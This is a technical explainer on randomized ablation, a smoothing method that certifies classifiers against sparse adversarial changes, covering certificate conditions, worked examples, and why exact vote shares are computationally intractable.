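# Randomized smoothing over fixed-weight masks: why the exact probabilities cannot be computed and what is used instead

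## A classifier that votes over masked copies of its input

Randomized smoothing is a family of methods for making a classifier, a model that assigns one of several labels to an input, provably insensitive to small changes in that input. These methods run the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and return the most common label. The best-known form adds Gaussian noise to an image, and its guarantee covers changes whose total size is small, however many pixels they affect. Smoothing over masks instead hides most of the input, keeping only a fixed number of features (pixels of an image, words of a text, or tokens of a prompt) in each copy. Its guarantee covers changes of any size to a few features.

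Researchers call a change of this second kind a sparse attack. The attacker, who may know everything about the model, chooses up to r of the d features and gives them whatever values do the most harm, leaving the rest unchanged. The size of the attack is its L0 distance, the number of features changed, so a pixel that turns from black to white counts the same as one that becomes a shade lighter. Levine and Feizi (2019) introduced the masked form of smoothing in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* and named it randomized ablation. They count a colour pixel once, no matter how many of its three colour channels differ.

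The method works because a changed feature rarely appears in a copy that hides nearly everything. If each copy of a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit keeps 45 pixels, a single changed pixel appears in 45/784 of the copies, a little under 6%. If the attacker changes eight pixels, about 62% of the copies contain none of them. Those copies are identical for the clean and attacked images, so the model gives them the same labels. Choosing the eight positions cleverly doesn't help the attacker, because every set of eight is hidden by the same number of masks. The attack can therefore change at most the remaining 38% of the votes, and a label that won by a wide enough margin still wins.

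### Masks, votes and vote shares

A mask is a binary vector with one entry per feature, where a one means that the feature is kept and a zero that it is hidden. The mask weight k is the number of ones, and it is the same for every mask. There are C(d,k) such masks, C(d,k) being the number of ways to choose k features out of d. Write x_m for the copy of the input x that remains after applying the mask m. The base classifier f is the ordinary model that labels one such copy. The vote share of a label c is then the fraction of all masks for which the base classifier answers c:

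p_c(x) = (1 / C(d,k)) · Σ 1[ f(x_m) = c ]

The sum runs over all masks m of weight k, and the bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 otherwise. The smoothed classifier g returns the label with the largest vote share. The shares of all labels add up to one, and with three or more labels the largest share may be less than half.

Most papers write the same quantity as a probability. *EnsembleSHAP* (Wang and Jia, 2026), for instance, defines p_c as an expected value over a random subset of k features, where each subset has probability 1/C(d,k). The smoothed classifier g is still a deterministic function of the input once f and k are fixed, although this wording can suggest that it behaves randomly. Chance enters only when someone estimates the vote shares from a sample of masks, which is necessary for ordinary images because there are far too many masks to run.

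As Wang and Jia point out, the definition also requires only black-box access to the base classifier, so the same construction works with a small convolutional network or a large language model.

### Ten words and 45 masks

For example, suppose the input is a text of ten words and each mask keeps two of them, which gives C(10,2) = (10 · 9)/2 = 45 masks. There are two labels, A and B. On this text, the base classifier votes A if the mask keeps at least one of words 1 to 4, and B otherwise. The text could be a film review whose first four words contain the praise, with A meaning "positive".

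| Words the mask keeps | Number of masks | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Two of words 1–4 | C(4,2) = 6 | A |
| One of words 1–4 and one of words 5–10 | 4 · 6 = 24 | A |
| Two of words 5–10 | C(6,2) = 15 | B |

Label A therefore gets 6 + 24 = 30 votes, and its vote share is p_A = 30/45 = 2/3. Label B has p_B = 15/45 = 1/3, and the smoothed classifier returns A. Computing these exact values takes 45 runs of the base classifier.

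Suppose an attacker replaces one word. Each word appears in nine masks, once with each of the nine other words. The remaining 36 masks hide the replaced word, so their votes don't change.

### What stands in for a hidden feature

The model still needs an input at each hidden position. Levine and Feizi use a symbol, NULL, which means "no information about this pixel" and differs from every real pixel value, including black. If the image is [0, 1, 1, 0, 1] and the mask keeps positions 2, 4 and 5, the masked copy is [NULL, 1, NULL, 0, 1]. If hidden pixels were set to black instead, the network could not distinguish them from dark ones, which matters a good deal when most of the copy is hidden.

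A neural network takes numbers, so NULL needs a numerical form. For greyscale images, Levine and Feizi double the number of channels and encode a pixel of brightness s as the pair (s, 1 − s). White becomes (1, 0), black (0, 1) and mid-grey (0.5, 0.5). NULL is (0, 0), which cannot be confused with a real pixel because a real pixel's channels always add up to 1. They wanted NULL to be equally far from every colour so that the network would not lean towards reading it as any one colour. The encoding achieves this if distance is measured as the sum of the absolute differences, which is 1 for every shade. In ordinary straight-line distance, mid-grey is somewhat closer to NULL than black and white are. Colour images go from three channels to six in the same way, and NULL is six zeros.

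The robustness guarantee holds for any encoding that produces identical masked copies from two inputs that agree on the kept features, and any constant filler does this. The encoding still affects how often the base classifier answers correctly, and so how large a lead the right label has.

For text, the usual filler is the [MASK] token. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RobustMask*, chose it because BERT-type models are pretrained to predict the words it hides. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, argue that chat models, which generate text from left to right, were not trained on such a token, and that inserting it degrades their answers. They think deleting the hidden tokens is no better, because the remaining tokens move up and the model misreads their order. They instead leave every token in place and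 block the attention mechanism, through which one position draws on others, from using the hidden ones.

### Why the base classifier trains on masked inputs

An ordinary image classifier is not trained on images with 94% of their pixels missing, so there is no reason to expect its votes on them to be useful. Levine and Feizi therefore train the base classifier on masked images, using the same k for training and prediction. To save time, they apply the same mask to every image in a training batch. The smoothed classifier only counts the base classifier's votes, so it needs no separate training.

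Networks can still classify some images fairly well from a small fraction of their pixels. *Dropping Pixels for Adversarial Robustness* (2019), which proposes training on subsampled images as a defence, reports that removing 90% of the pixels lowered accuracy by about 4% on traffic signs and 11% on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection. Levine and Feizi added the proof of robustness that this paper lacks.

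Language models clearly need training on masked inputs too. Cheng and colleagues observe that standard models become erratic when they must guess a prompt's intent from, say, half its tokens. Their task has two labels, refuse and comply, so if the base classifier is right on barely half of the masked copies, the vote is too close to certify anything. They therefore fine-tune the model on masked prompts labelled safe or unsafe. Unlike Levine and Feizi, they vary the number of kept tokens during training, so one model can be used at several values of k.

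Training on masked copies can be slow. *RS-Del* (2023) adapted randomized ablation to the bytes of program files for malware detection and found that the model converged more slowly than one trained on files with bytes deleted, even after efforts to speed it up.

### Fixed-weight masks and independent masks

Another way to draw a random mask is to toss a biased coin for each feature. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) smooths a classifier this way, keeping each feature independently with probability λ, so at λ = 1/2 half the features drop out on average. The number of features kept varies from copy to copy, whereas fixed-weight masks keep exactly k features in every copy.

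Independent coin flips that keep each word with probability 0.2 also keep two words of the ten-word text on average, but only about 30% of copies keep exactly two. About 11% are blank, and about 32% keep three or more. All 2^10 = 1,024 masks can occur, with unequal probabilities, so the vote share is a weighted sum, not a simple count of masks. If the base classifier follows the same rule as before, it votes B only when words 1 to 4 are all hidden, which happens with probability 0.8^4 ≈ 0.41. The share of A is then 0.59, compared with 0.67 for fixed-weight masks. A certificate computed for one kind of mask therefore cannot use vote shares from the other.

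Fixed-weight masks never produce a blank copy, and they let the base classifier train on copies that all show the same number of features. Independent masks make the arithmetic simpler. If each feature is kept with probability λ, then r changed features all stay hidden with probability (1 − λ)^r, whatever the length of the input. The two designs also become more alike as inputs get longer. For example, when independent masks keep an average of 45 out of 784 pixels, the standard deviation is only about 6.5 pixels.

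Two related methods randomize each feature independently and also differ from randomized ablation in what they do to the features they don't keep. *RS-Del* deletes bytes instead of blanking them, which makes the copies shorter. Its guarantee extends to attackers who insert or delete bytes, whereas randomized ablation covers only substitutions. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), developed at the same time as Levine and Feizi's work, either keeps a feature or replaces it with a different value drawn at random. The copies don't mark which values are genuine, so the base classifier has to handle false values instead of missing ones marked NULL.

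### The letter ρ

Papers on this subject use ρ for different quantities, so a reader needs to know which one is meant before using a formula. In Levine and Feizi, ρ is the attack size, written r here. In Liu and colleagues, it is the fraction of words that the mask hides, so a text of T words keeps k = T − ρT of them. A fraction is convenient because texts differ in length. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) uses ρ for the number of hidden features, which are the zeros in a binary mask vector. For the ten-word text with one replaced word and a mask that keeps two words, ρ is therefore 1, 0.8 or 8, respectively.

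A paper may mark hidden features with ones and kept features with zeros, so that each mask has d − k ones. Confusing this convention with the opposite one doesn't change the number of masks, because choosing which features to keep also determines which to hide, so C(d,k) = C(d,d−k). For example, C(10,2) and C(10,8) are both 45. But it can affect the hit probability, which is the chance that a mask keeps at least one changed feature. That formula needs the number of kept features, and entering the number of hidden ones gives a wrong result.

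### Where the method comes from and where it is in use

Voting over random subsets of features predates the concern with attacks. In *The Random Subspace Method for Constructing Decision Forests*, Ho (1998) wanted decision trees that fit their training data perfectly and still did well on new data. Her procedure picks a random subset of the features, sets all others to a constant such as zero, trains a tree on what is left, and repeats this for many subsets. The trees then decide, in effect, by plurality vote. Ho noted that each tree ignores any difference confined to the features it did not receive. The later guarantee relies on this property, but she valued it for accuracy on unseen data. She also asked what would happen if one used all possible subspaces. Levine and Feizi's smoothed classifier is defined by a vote over all subsets of one size, with a single network in place of many trees.

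Levine and Feizi applied the method to images, from handwritten digits to ImageNet photographs. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, extended it to text classification, where earlier guarantees had assumed that the defender knows how the attacker picks synonyms. Liu and colleagues use it in search ranking to try to stop a doctored document from rising into the top results. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *MMCert*, apply it to models that take several kinds of input, such as a camera image and a depth image of the same road, and keep a fixed number of elements from each. Cheng and colleagues apply it to language-model prompts. They mask only the user's text and always keep the system prompt and chat template, which the attacker cannot change, so d counts only the user's tokens.

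## How vote shares become a robustness certificate

To certify a label, one first bounds how much an attack of a given size can change any vote share, then checks that the winning label's lead is too large for such changes to overturn. Levine and Feizi proved the bound almost entirely by counting.

### How far an attack can move a vote share

Let x be the clean input and x′ the attacked one, and suppose they differ in exactly r features. Call a mask a miss if it hides all r changed features and a hit if it keeps at least one of them. A miss keeps k of the d − r unchanged features, so there are C(d−r,k) misses. The remaining C(d,k) − C(d−r,k) masks are hits.

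If m is a miss, the copies x_m and x′_m are identical, so a deterministic base classifier gives them the same label. Each label c therefore gets the same number of votes, M_c, from the misses before and after the attack.

The hits are different, because they show features that the attacker chose, and the proof assumes nothing about how the base classifier responds to them. It uses only the fact that the number of hits voting for c lies between zero and the number of all hits. Write H_c for that number before the attack and H′_c for it afterwards:

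votes for c on x = M_c + H_c

votes for c on x′ = M_c + H′_c

M_c cancels when one line is subtracted from the other. The difference H′_c − H_c is at most the number of hits, and at least minus that number. Dividing by the number of masks gives the bound:

|p_c(x′) − p_c(x)| ≤ Δ(r) = 1 − C(d−r,k)/C(d,k)

Δ(r) is the hit probability. An attacker who changes fewer than r features produces fewer hits, so the bound also covers smaller attacks. If the base classifier samples its answers, as a chat model may, the argument still holds when each vote is replaced by the probability of answering c.

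### Computing the hit probability

The two binomial coefficients are enormous for an image, but their ratio is a short product. Take the changed features one at a time. A random mask hides the first with probability (d−k)/d. If it does, d − k − 1 of the other d − 1 features are hidden ones, so it also hides the next with probability (d−k−1)/(d−1), and so on:

Δ(r) = 1 − (d−k)/d · (d−k−1)/(d−1) · … · (d−k−r+1)/(d−r+1)

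The formula has one fraction for each changed feature, and with a single change it reduces to k/d. In the ten-word text with two kept words, Δ(1) is 2/10, or 9 masks out of 45, and Δ(2) is 1 − (8/10)(7/9) = 17/45.

This can be done on a pocket calculator. The formula doesn't depend on the image or the model, so one list of values works for every input of the same length. The hard part is computing the vote shares, which are the only values that require running the base classifier.

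### Two conditions for a certificate

Suppose label A wins on the clean input. After an attack on r features it still has a share of at least p_A − Δ(r). If that is more than half, no other label can catch up. This is the majority condition:

p_A − Δ(r) > 1/2

The same bound limits the rivals. The runner-up B can rise to p_B + Δ(r) at most, and a label that started below B has a lower ceiling still. A therefore also keeps its place under the runner-up condition:

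p_A − Δ(r) > p_B + Δ(r)

In other words, A's lead must exceed 2Δ(r). The factor of two is needed because a single hit can move a vote from A to B, which reduces the lead by two.

With two labels, p_B = 1 − p_A, so the runner-up condition is the same as the majority condition. The two are also the same with more labels if B holds every vote that A doesn't. Otherwise the runner-up condition is easier to meet, because p_B is less than 1 − p_A. Lee and colleagues likewise note that, for their own certificate, requiring more than half of the votes is exact for two labels but only sufficient for more.

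The difference can be large. Suppose each mask keeps 45 pixels of a 784-pixel image of a digit, and the vote shares are 0.55 for A and 0.05 for each of the nine other digits. The majority condition requires Δ(r) to be below 0.05, but Δ(1) is 0.057, so it cannot certify even one changed pixel. The runner-up condition requires Δ(r) to be below 0.25, which holds for up to four changed pixels.

Levine and Feizi nevertheless used the majority condition in their experiments. They worried that bounding every label's share at once would lose more precision than it gained, because in practice p_A and p_B are confidence bounds from a sample of masks. Jia, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Almost Tight L0-Norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions Against Adversarial Perturbations*, compared the two approaches on 500 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Against one changed pixel, bounding the rivals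 separately raised the proportion of images with a certified correct label from 70.4% to 74.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 60.2% to 63.4% on ImageNet. Against five changed pixels, the gains were 2.6 and 2.2 percentage points. So the worry looks unfounded at their sample size of 100,000 masks per image, even with ImageNet's thousand labels.

### What the conditions demand for handwritten digits

For 784 pixels and masks of weight 45, the product formula gives these thresholds, rounded to three places:

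| Changed pixels r | Δ(r) | Share p_A must exceed | Or lead p_A − p_B must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 | 0.557 | 0.115 |
| 2 | 0.112 | 0.612 | 0.223 |
| 3 | 0.163 | 0.663 | 0.325 |
| 4 | 0.211 | 0.711 | 0.422 |
| 5 | 0.256 | 0.756 | 0.513 |
| 6 | 0.299 | 0.799 | 0.599 |
| 7 | 0.340 | 0.840 | 0.680 |
| 8 | 0.378 | 0.878 | 0.756 |
| 9 | 0.414 | 0.914 | 0.828 |
| 10 | 0.448 | 0.948 | 0.896 |
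| 11 | 0.480 | 0.980 | 0.961 |
| 12 | 0.511 | impossible | impossible |

To certify a prediction against changes to eight pixels, the base classifier must give the same answer on at least about 88% of the masks. For eleven pixels, it must do so on at least 98%. For twelve or more, the required share exceeds 100%, so this method cannot certify the prediction.

Levine and Feizi report a median certified radius of eight pixels at this mask weight, counting misclassified digits as failures. By the table, this means the right label's share was provably above 0.878 for at least half of the test digits and provably above 0.914 for fewer than half.

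### The ten words: no certificate, and an attack that works

In the ten-word text, A has 30 of the 45 votes, and one changed word produces nine hits. A is then guaranteed only 21 votes, which is fewer than half. A would need 32 votes before the change for a certificate against one changed word. The runner-up condition must give the same answer when there are only two labels, and it does, because A leads by 15 votes and needs a lead of more than 18.

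A failed condition means only that robustness is unproven, but in this example an attack does exist. Suppose the attacker replaces word 1 with a word that makes the base classifier vote B on every copy that shows it. All nine masks that keep word 1 then switch their votes from A to B. The other 36 masks still give 21 votes to A and 15 to B. The total is now 21 for A and 24 for B, so the smoothed classifier's label changes.

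The effect of a replacement depends on the new word and its position. If the new word is neutral, the three masks that pair it with one of words 2 to 4 still vote A, and A still wins by 24 votes to 21. Only four of the nine masks that keep word 5 vote A before the change, so even the worst replacement there leaves A with 26 votes.

The vote share reflects none of this. Another base classifier could also give A 30 votes on this text but spread them evenly, so that each word appears in six of the masks that vote A. A single replacement could then take at most six votes from A, and A would still win by at least 24 to 21. But its share is still 30/45, so the condition still fails. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) describes this as a general feature of smoothing certificates: the bound depends only on the share, which is why it applies to any classifier without modification. It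 must therefore hold even for the most fragile classifier with that share.

Zeng and colleagues recover some of the lost information in their work on text. They define β as the proportion of hits that vote for c on the clean text, and prove that c's share falls by at most β·Δ(r). This follows from the counting above, because an attack can only take away votes that c had. In the ten-word example, β is 1 if the attacker replaces word 1 and 4/9 if the attacker replaces word 5. With the evenly spread votes, β is 6/9 for every word, which is low enough to certify one change.

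β depends on which features the attacker changes, so a valid certificate has to use the largest β over all possible choices. There are ten choices if the attacker changes one word out of ten, and C(d,r) if the attacker changes r features out of d.

### Why vote shares alone cannot prove more

Jia and colleagues prove that the runner-up condition is the best possible without more information about the base classifier by constructing a worst case. Some masked copies can come only from the clean input, some only from the attacked one, and some from both. Suppose the base classifier outputs A on every clean-only copy and B on every attacked-only copy, with its outputs on the common copies distributed so that the clean shares are p_A and p_B. The attack then lowers A's share by Δ(r) and raises B's by the same amount. If A's lead was 2Δ(r) or less, A loses or ties. The successful attack on word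 1 has this form.

A vote share is a whole number of masks divided by C(d,k), so it must be a multiple of 1/C(d,k). Rounding a lower bound on p_A up to the next multiple, or an upper bound on p_B down to the previous one, therefore keeps the bound valid and can tighten it slightly.

With 45 masks, rounding can decide whether a change is certified. Suppose we know only that p_A is at least 0.69. Subtracting Δ(1) = 0.2 leaves 0.49, so the majority condition fails. But 0.69 of 45 masks is 31.05, so A must have at least 32 votes. Its share is therefore at least 32/45, or about 0.711, which is enough to certify one change. With more than 10^70 masks, rounding moves a bound by less than 10^−70, so Jia and colleagues found negligible differences from Levine and Feizi's condition on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

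### Keeping half of the features certifies nothing

The best possible vote is unanimous, with p_A = 1 and p_B = 0. Both conditions then reduce to Δ(r) < 1/2, so no vote can certify r changes if the hit probability Δ(r) is 1/2 or more. Since Δ(1) = k/d, masks that keep half or more of the features cannot certify even one change.

Suppose a text has ten words and each mask keeps five. There are 252 such masks, and each word appears in 126 of them. A base classifier could vote A on every copy of the clean text and B on every copy that contains the replacement word. Replacing one word would then turn a vote of 252 to 0 into a tie, so no certificate is possible. With four kept words, Δ(1) is 0.4 and a certificate is possible if A gets more than 90% of the votes.

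Zeng and colleagues' refinement has the same limit, because the votes guaranteed to stay with A all come from misses, which make up only 1 − Δ(r) of the masks. *MaskPure* (2024) lists one-word certificates for masked texts that keep 60% of their words, but no vote share can support a certificate at that rate.

The limit also caps the certified radius at smaller mask weights. Each fraction in the product for Δ(r) is at most 1 − k/d, so r must stay below about 0.69 · d/k. For ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, the exact caps are 69 changed pixels when 500 are kept, 34 when 1,000 are kept and 17 when 2,000 are kept. For correctly classified images, Levine and Feizi report median radii of 63, 33 and 16. The mask weight seems to limit the certified radius for these images more than the quality of the base classifier does.

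A classifier can be more robust than its votes can prove. On handwritten digits with 45 kept pixels, no certificate can exceed eleven pixels, but the black-box attack that Levine and Feizi ran on 275 images had to change a median of 31 pixels, though a stronger attack might need to change fewer.

### Certifying a place among the top labels

Some systems return several labels, such as the three most likely products in a photograph. K denotes the number of labels returned, since k already denotes the mask weight. The certificate then concerns whether A stays among the top K labels. To push A out, an attacker must raise K other labels to A's vote share.

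The obvious method, comparing A with one rival at a time, overstates what the attacker can do. In the digit example, A has a share of 0.55 and each other label has 0.05; suppose K is 3. For seven changed pixels Δ is 0.34, so A could fall to 0.21 while any one rival could rise to 0.39. A rival-by-rival comparison therefore certifies only four pixels, as before. But three rivals cannot all reach 0.39, because each vote from the hits can go to only one label. Together they can have at most 0.15 + 0.34 = 0.49, an average of about 0.16, so at least one stays below A's 0.21 and A remains in the top three.

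Jia and colleagues turn this into a general condition. Take the K rivals with the largest shares, and let S_t be the sum of the t smallest shares among them. A stays in the top K if, for at least one t from 1 to K,

p_A − Δ(r) > (S_t + Δ(r)) / t

The right-hand side is the highest average that those t rivals can reach, and the weakest of them cannot exceed it. Trying every t matters because a strong rival may already be ahead of A, and including it would only raise the average. With K = 1, the formula reduces to the runner-up condition. In the digit example, t = 3 gives the best result and certifies seven pixels.

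The title's "almost tight" refers to the case where K is greater than 1. If the condition certifies r changes but not r + 1, there is a base classifier with the same share bounds for which r + 2 changes push A out of the top K or into a tie. Whether r + 1 changes could be certified remains open, so the stated radius may be one feature too small. This gap arises because the worst-case attacker needs to bring several rivals to exactly the same vote share, which may not be possible with whole votes, so the proof allows one more changed feature to make up the difference. For K = 1 there is only one rival to lift, and the radius is exact.

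With five changed pixels, Jia and colleagues certify the correct label as the top answer for 60.8% of ImageNet images and as one of the top three for 69.2%. The corresponding figures on CIFAR-10 are 63.6% and 78.0%. Part of the increase is because the top-three task is easier even without an attack.

The same overcounting arises with patch attacks, which change a connected region of an image. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which nine of 17 partly hidden copies vote panda, four vote cat and four vote dog. The patch appears in three of the copies that vote panda, so the attacker can change three votes. Panda could fall to six votes while either cat or dog rises to seven, so a rival-by-rival comparison guarantees panda only third place. But raising both cat and dog to six would require changing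 four votes, so panda is certain to stay in the top two. On ImageNet, with patches of size 96, the paper's method of counting the votes jointly kept a certified accuracy of up to 57.3%, while the earlier rival-by-rival method fell to zero.

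## Why the exact vote shares cannot be computed

The exact vote share is a sum with one term per mask, and each term requires a run of the base classifier. Levine and Feizi say only that computing it directly may be infeasible, depending on the base classifier's architecture, and then turn to sampling. For images, the sum has far too many terms for any computer to evaluate one by one. For some special models, a cleverer method can compute the same total without running the classifier on every mask, but there are good reasons, of varying strength, to think this is impossible for neural networks in general.

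### Counting the masks

C(d,k) is a product of k fractions, so small cases are quick to check. If a text has 20 words and each mask keeps five of them, the number of masks is

C(20,5) = (20 · 19 · 18 · 17 · 16) / (5 · 4 · 3 · 2 · 1) = 1,860,480 / 120 = 15,504

For a 784-pixel digit and masks that keep 45 pixels, the product is 784/45 · 783/44 · … · 740/1. Each of the 45 factors is at least 17, so the product is above 10^55. The later factors are much larger than 17, which brings the product to about 4 × 10^73.

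| Input | d | k | Number of masks | Time at a billion runs per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten words | 10 | 2 | 45 | under a microsecond |
| 20 words | 20 | 5 | 15,504 | 16 microseconds |
| 50 words | 50 | 25 | 1.3 × 10^14 | 35 hours |
| Handwritten digit, 28 × 28 | 784 | 45 | 4 × 10^73 | 10^57 years |
| Small photograph, 32 × 32 | 1,024 | 75 | 1.5 × 10^115 | 5 × 10^98 years |
| ImageNet photograph, 224 × 224 | 50,176 | 1,000 | 3.5 × 10^2128 | 10^2112 years |

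The sum for the digit requires 4 × 10^73 runs. At 10^9 runs per second, it would take 4 × 10^64 seconds, or roughly 1.3 × 10^57 years. The universe is about 1.4 × 10^10 years old. A computer a million times faster would still need roughly 1.3 × 10^51 years.

A billion runs per second is also a generous assumption. At a thousand per second, the 50-word text would take 4,000 years. That row assumes masks that keep half the words, which gives the largest possible number of masks for a 50-word text, but such masks can't certify anything. Keeping ten words gives about 10^10 masks, which would take four months at the same rate. So exact computation is rarely realistic except for short texts with few kept words.

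Storing and reusing answers doesn't shorten the sum, because two different masks never produce the same copy of the image. The NULL symbol marks each hidden position, so the copies differ even if the image is entirely black.

### How the count grows with the input

The independent coin flips from the comparison of mask designs give a quick estimate of C(d,k). Suppose each feature stays with probability q = k/d. Any particular mask with k ones then turns up with probability q^k · (1 − q)^(d−k). This equals 2^(−d·H(q)), where H is the binary entropy, a standard measure of the uncertainty of a biased coin:

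H(q) = −q · log₂ q − (1 − q) · log₂(1 − q)

All the masks of weight k together have a probability of at most 1, so there can be at most 2^(d·H(q)) of them. There are d + 1 possible numbers of kept features, and k is the likeliest, so the masks of weight k also have a combined probability of at least 1/(d + 1). Together, these two facts give

2^(d·H(k/d)) / (d + 1) ≤ C(d,k) ≤ 2^(d·H(k/d))

log₂ C(d,k) is approximately d · H(k/d). For the ten-word text, H(0.2) is 0.722, which gives an upper bound of 2^7.22, or about 149. The true count of 45 is 30% of that bound, which is also the share of coin-flip copies that keep exactly two words. For the digit, H(45/784) is 0.317, and the bound is 2^248.5, or 10^74.8, about sixteen times the true count. Stirling's formula for factorials gives a correction. Subtracting ½ · log₂(2π · d · q · (1 − q)) from the exponent lowers the estimate to 2^244.5, which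 matches the true count.

How fast the number of masks grows depends on whether k increases with the input length d. If k stays fixed, the count C(d,k) is at most d^k, a polynomial in d. With two kept words, a text of 10 words has 45 masks, one of 20 words has 190 and one of 1,000 words has 499,500, all of which a computer can handle. But if the masks keep a fixed fraction of the features, H(k/d) is constant and the count grows exponentially with d. Keeping a fifth of the words gives 45 masks for 10 words, 4,845 for 20, about 77 million for 40 and about 5 × 10^20 for 100.

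Polynomial growth keeps the number of masks manageable only when k is small. With k fixed at 45, doubling the number of pixels from 784 to 1,568 multiplies the number of masks by more than 3 × 10^13.

### Why averaging the masks first gives the wrong answer

Running the base classifier once on the average of all the masked copies does not, in general, give the vote shares, though the average is easy to compute. Each feature appears in a fraction k/d of the masks, so the average is the original input with every feature multiplied by k/d. For the digit, a white pixel encoded as (1, 0) becomes (0.057, 0).

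Running the base classifier once on the average of the masked inputs would give its average output if that output were a weighted sum of the inputs. A vote is not a weighted sum, because it jumps from one label to another when a score crosses a threshold, and a neural network applies many nonlinear functions to compute that score.

In the ten-word text, running the base classifier once on the averaged mask gives the wrong class. The variable z_i is 1 if the mask keeps word i and 0 if it hides it. The classifier votes A when z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4 is at least 1. In the averaged mask every z_i is 0.2, so the sum is 0.8 and the single run returns B, even though A wins the real vote 30 to 15.

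A base classifier that outputs a score instead of a label has the same problem. Take the score min(1, z_1 + z_2 + z_3 + z_4), which is 1 for every mask that votes A and 0 for the others. Its average over the 45 masks is 30/45, or about 0.67, but its value at the averaged mask is 0.8. The difference comes from the six masks that keep two of the first four words, where the second word adds nothing to the score. The averaged mask counts that word in full. It doesn't record which words appear together, and a nonlinear model's output depends on that information.

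### What a method must ask if it sees only the answers

A deterministic method that can query the base classifier's label for any mask, but has no other information about the classifier, must query more than half of the masks to prove that a label has a majority. Users of commercial models often have only this kind of query access.

In the ten-word case, suppose the method has queried 22 masks and all of them returned A. The winner is still undetermined, because B would win by 23 to 22 if the other 23 masks all returned B. The method therefore needs at least 23 queries, and 23 are enough only if they all return the same label. In the worst case it needs all 45, because the first 44 might split evenly, and the last mask would then determine the winner.

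Certifying a prediction takes more queries than confirming that it has a majority. Under the majority condition, A needs 32 of the 45 votes to survive one changed word, so confirming the condition takes at least 32 queries. Showing that it fails can take as few as 14, because 14 votes for B leave at most 31 for A. In general, confirming the condition for r changed features takes more than (1/2 + Δ(r)) · C(d,k) queries. Finding the exact share requires querying every mask, because any omitted mask could change the total by one vote.

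For the digit, half of the masks is 2 × 10^73, so stopping early only halves a computation of 10^57 years. The bound holds regardless of computing power and relies on no unproved conjecture, but it applies only when the answer must be certain. If a method draws masks at random and accepts a small probability of error, the number of queries it needs doesn't depend on the number of masks.

The known quantum algorithm would not make the exact sum computable either. Wollschläger, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *Discrete Randomized Smoothing Meets Quantum Computing*, study a related form of smoothing that flips each bit of a binary input at random. Exact evaluation there has to cover all 2^n altered versions of an n-bit input, which they call intractable as n grows. Their quantum algorithm holds all the versions in superposition and estimates the vote share with quadratically fewer model calls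 than random sampling needs for similar accuracy, or roughly a thousand calls instead of a million. The result is still an estimate, and its error shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of calls. Determining a share to within one mask out of 4 × 10^73 would therefore still take on the order of 10^73 calls.

### A small network whose vote share counts cliques

The query bound covers only methods that ask the network for labels. Someone who has the network's weights might find the total by analysing them instead. The table of votes for the ten words relied on this kind of analysis. The rule depends only on how many of words 1 to 4 the mask keeps, so three multiplications replaced 45 runs. Other models have enough structure for similar shortcuts. But no fast method can work for every network unless a large family of counting problems, widely believed to be intractable, turns out to be easy.

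The argument uses cliques. A graph is a set of points, some pairs of which are joined, and a clique is a group of points in which every pair is joined. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. He writes that nobody knows a significantly faster way to find such a group than to try all groups of 300.

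Take any graph with d points and let each feature of the input stand for one point. A mask of weight k then picks out k points. Levine and Feizi's encoding lets the network see which ones, because the two channels of a greyscale pixel add up to 1 if the mask keeps it and to 0 if it doesn't. Call this sum z_i, as before. For every pair of points i and j that the graph does not join, give the network one unit that computes

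max(0, z_i + z_j − 1)

This is 1 if the mask keeps both points and 0 otherwise. The network adds up all these units and answers "yes" if the total is zero. It therefore says yes exactly when the mask keeps no unjoined pair, which means that the kept points form a clique. Its vote share is

p_yes = (number of cliques of size k) / C(d,k)

C(d,k) is easy to compute, so multiplying the exact vote share by it would give the number of cliques. The network is small, with one hidden layer of at most d(d − 1)/2 units, or 306,936 for a 784-pixel image of a handwritten digit.

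The ten-word text fits this pattern, with a graph that joins every pair among words 5 to 10 and no others. Each joined pair is a clique of size two, and there are 15 of them, one for each mask that votes B. Counting pairs is easy, but counting cliques of size k becomes hard when k grows with the graph.

### What #P-hard means

The class NP contains yes-or-no problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as whether a graph has a clique of size k. The class #P contains the corresponding counting problems, such as how many cliques of size k the graph has. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in #P, where "fast" means that the running time is at most polynomial in the size of the input.

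Counting the solutions to a problem can be hard even when finding one is easy. Suppose there are n workers and n jobs, and each worker is qualified for some of the jobs. It is easy to find one way to give every worker a different job they are qualified for. The number of such assignments is the permanent of a table of zeros and ones, a quantity defined like the determinant but without the minus signs. As Fortnow recounts in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Leslie Valiant showed that computing this permanent is as hard as any problem in #P.

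Clique counting is also #P-hard, by a short reduction from #3-SAT, another standard #P-hard problem. #3-SAT asks for the number of true-or-false assignments that satisfy all of m conditions. Each condition involves three variables and rules out one of their eight combinations, leaving seven. The reduction uses a graph with one point for each condition and each of its seven permitted combinations, 7m points in all. Two points are joined if they belong to different conditions and agree on any variables they share. A clique of size m therefore contains exactly one point per condition, with no contradictions, and so gives a satisfying assignment. If every variable appears in some condition, each satisfying assignment also gives exactly one such clique, so the number of cliques of size m equals the number of satisfying assignments.

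In this construction d is 7m and k is m, so the masks keep one feature in seven and Δ(1) is 1/7, well within the range where certificates are possible. The hard cases can therefore occur at ordinary mask weights.

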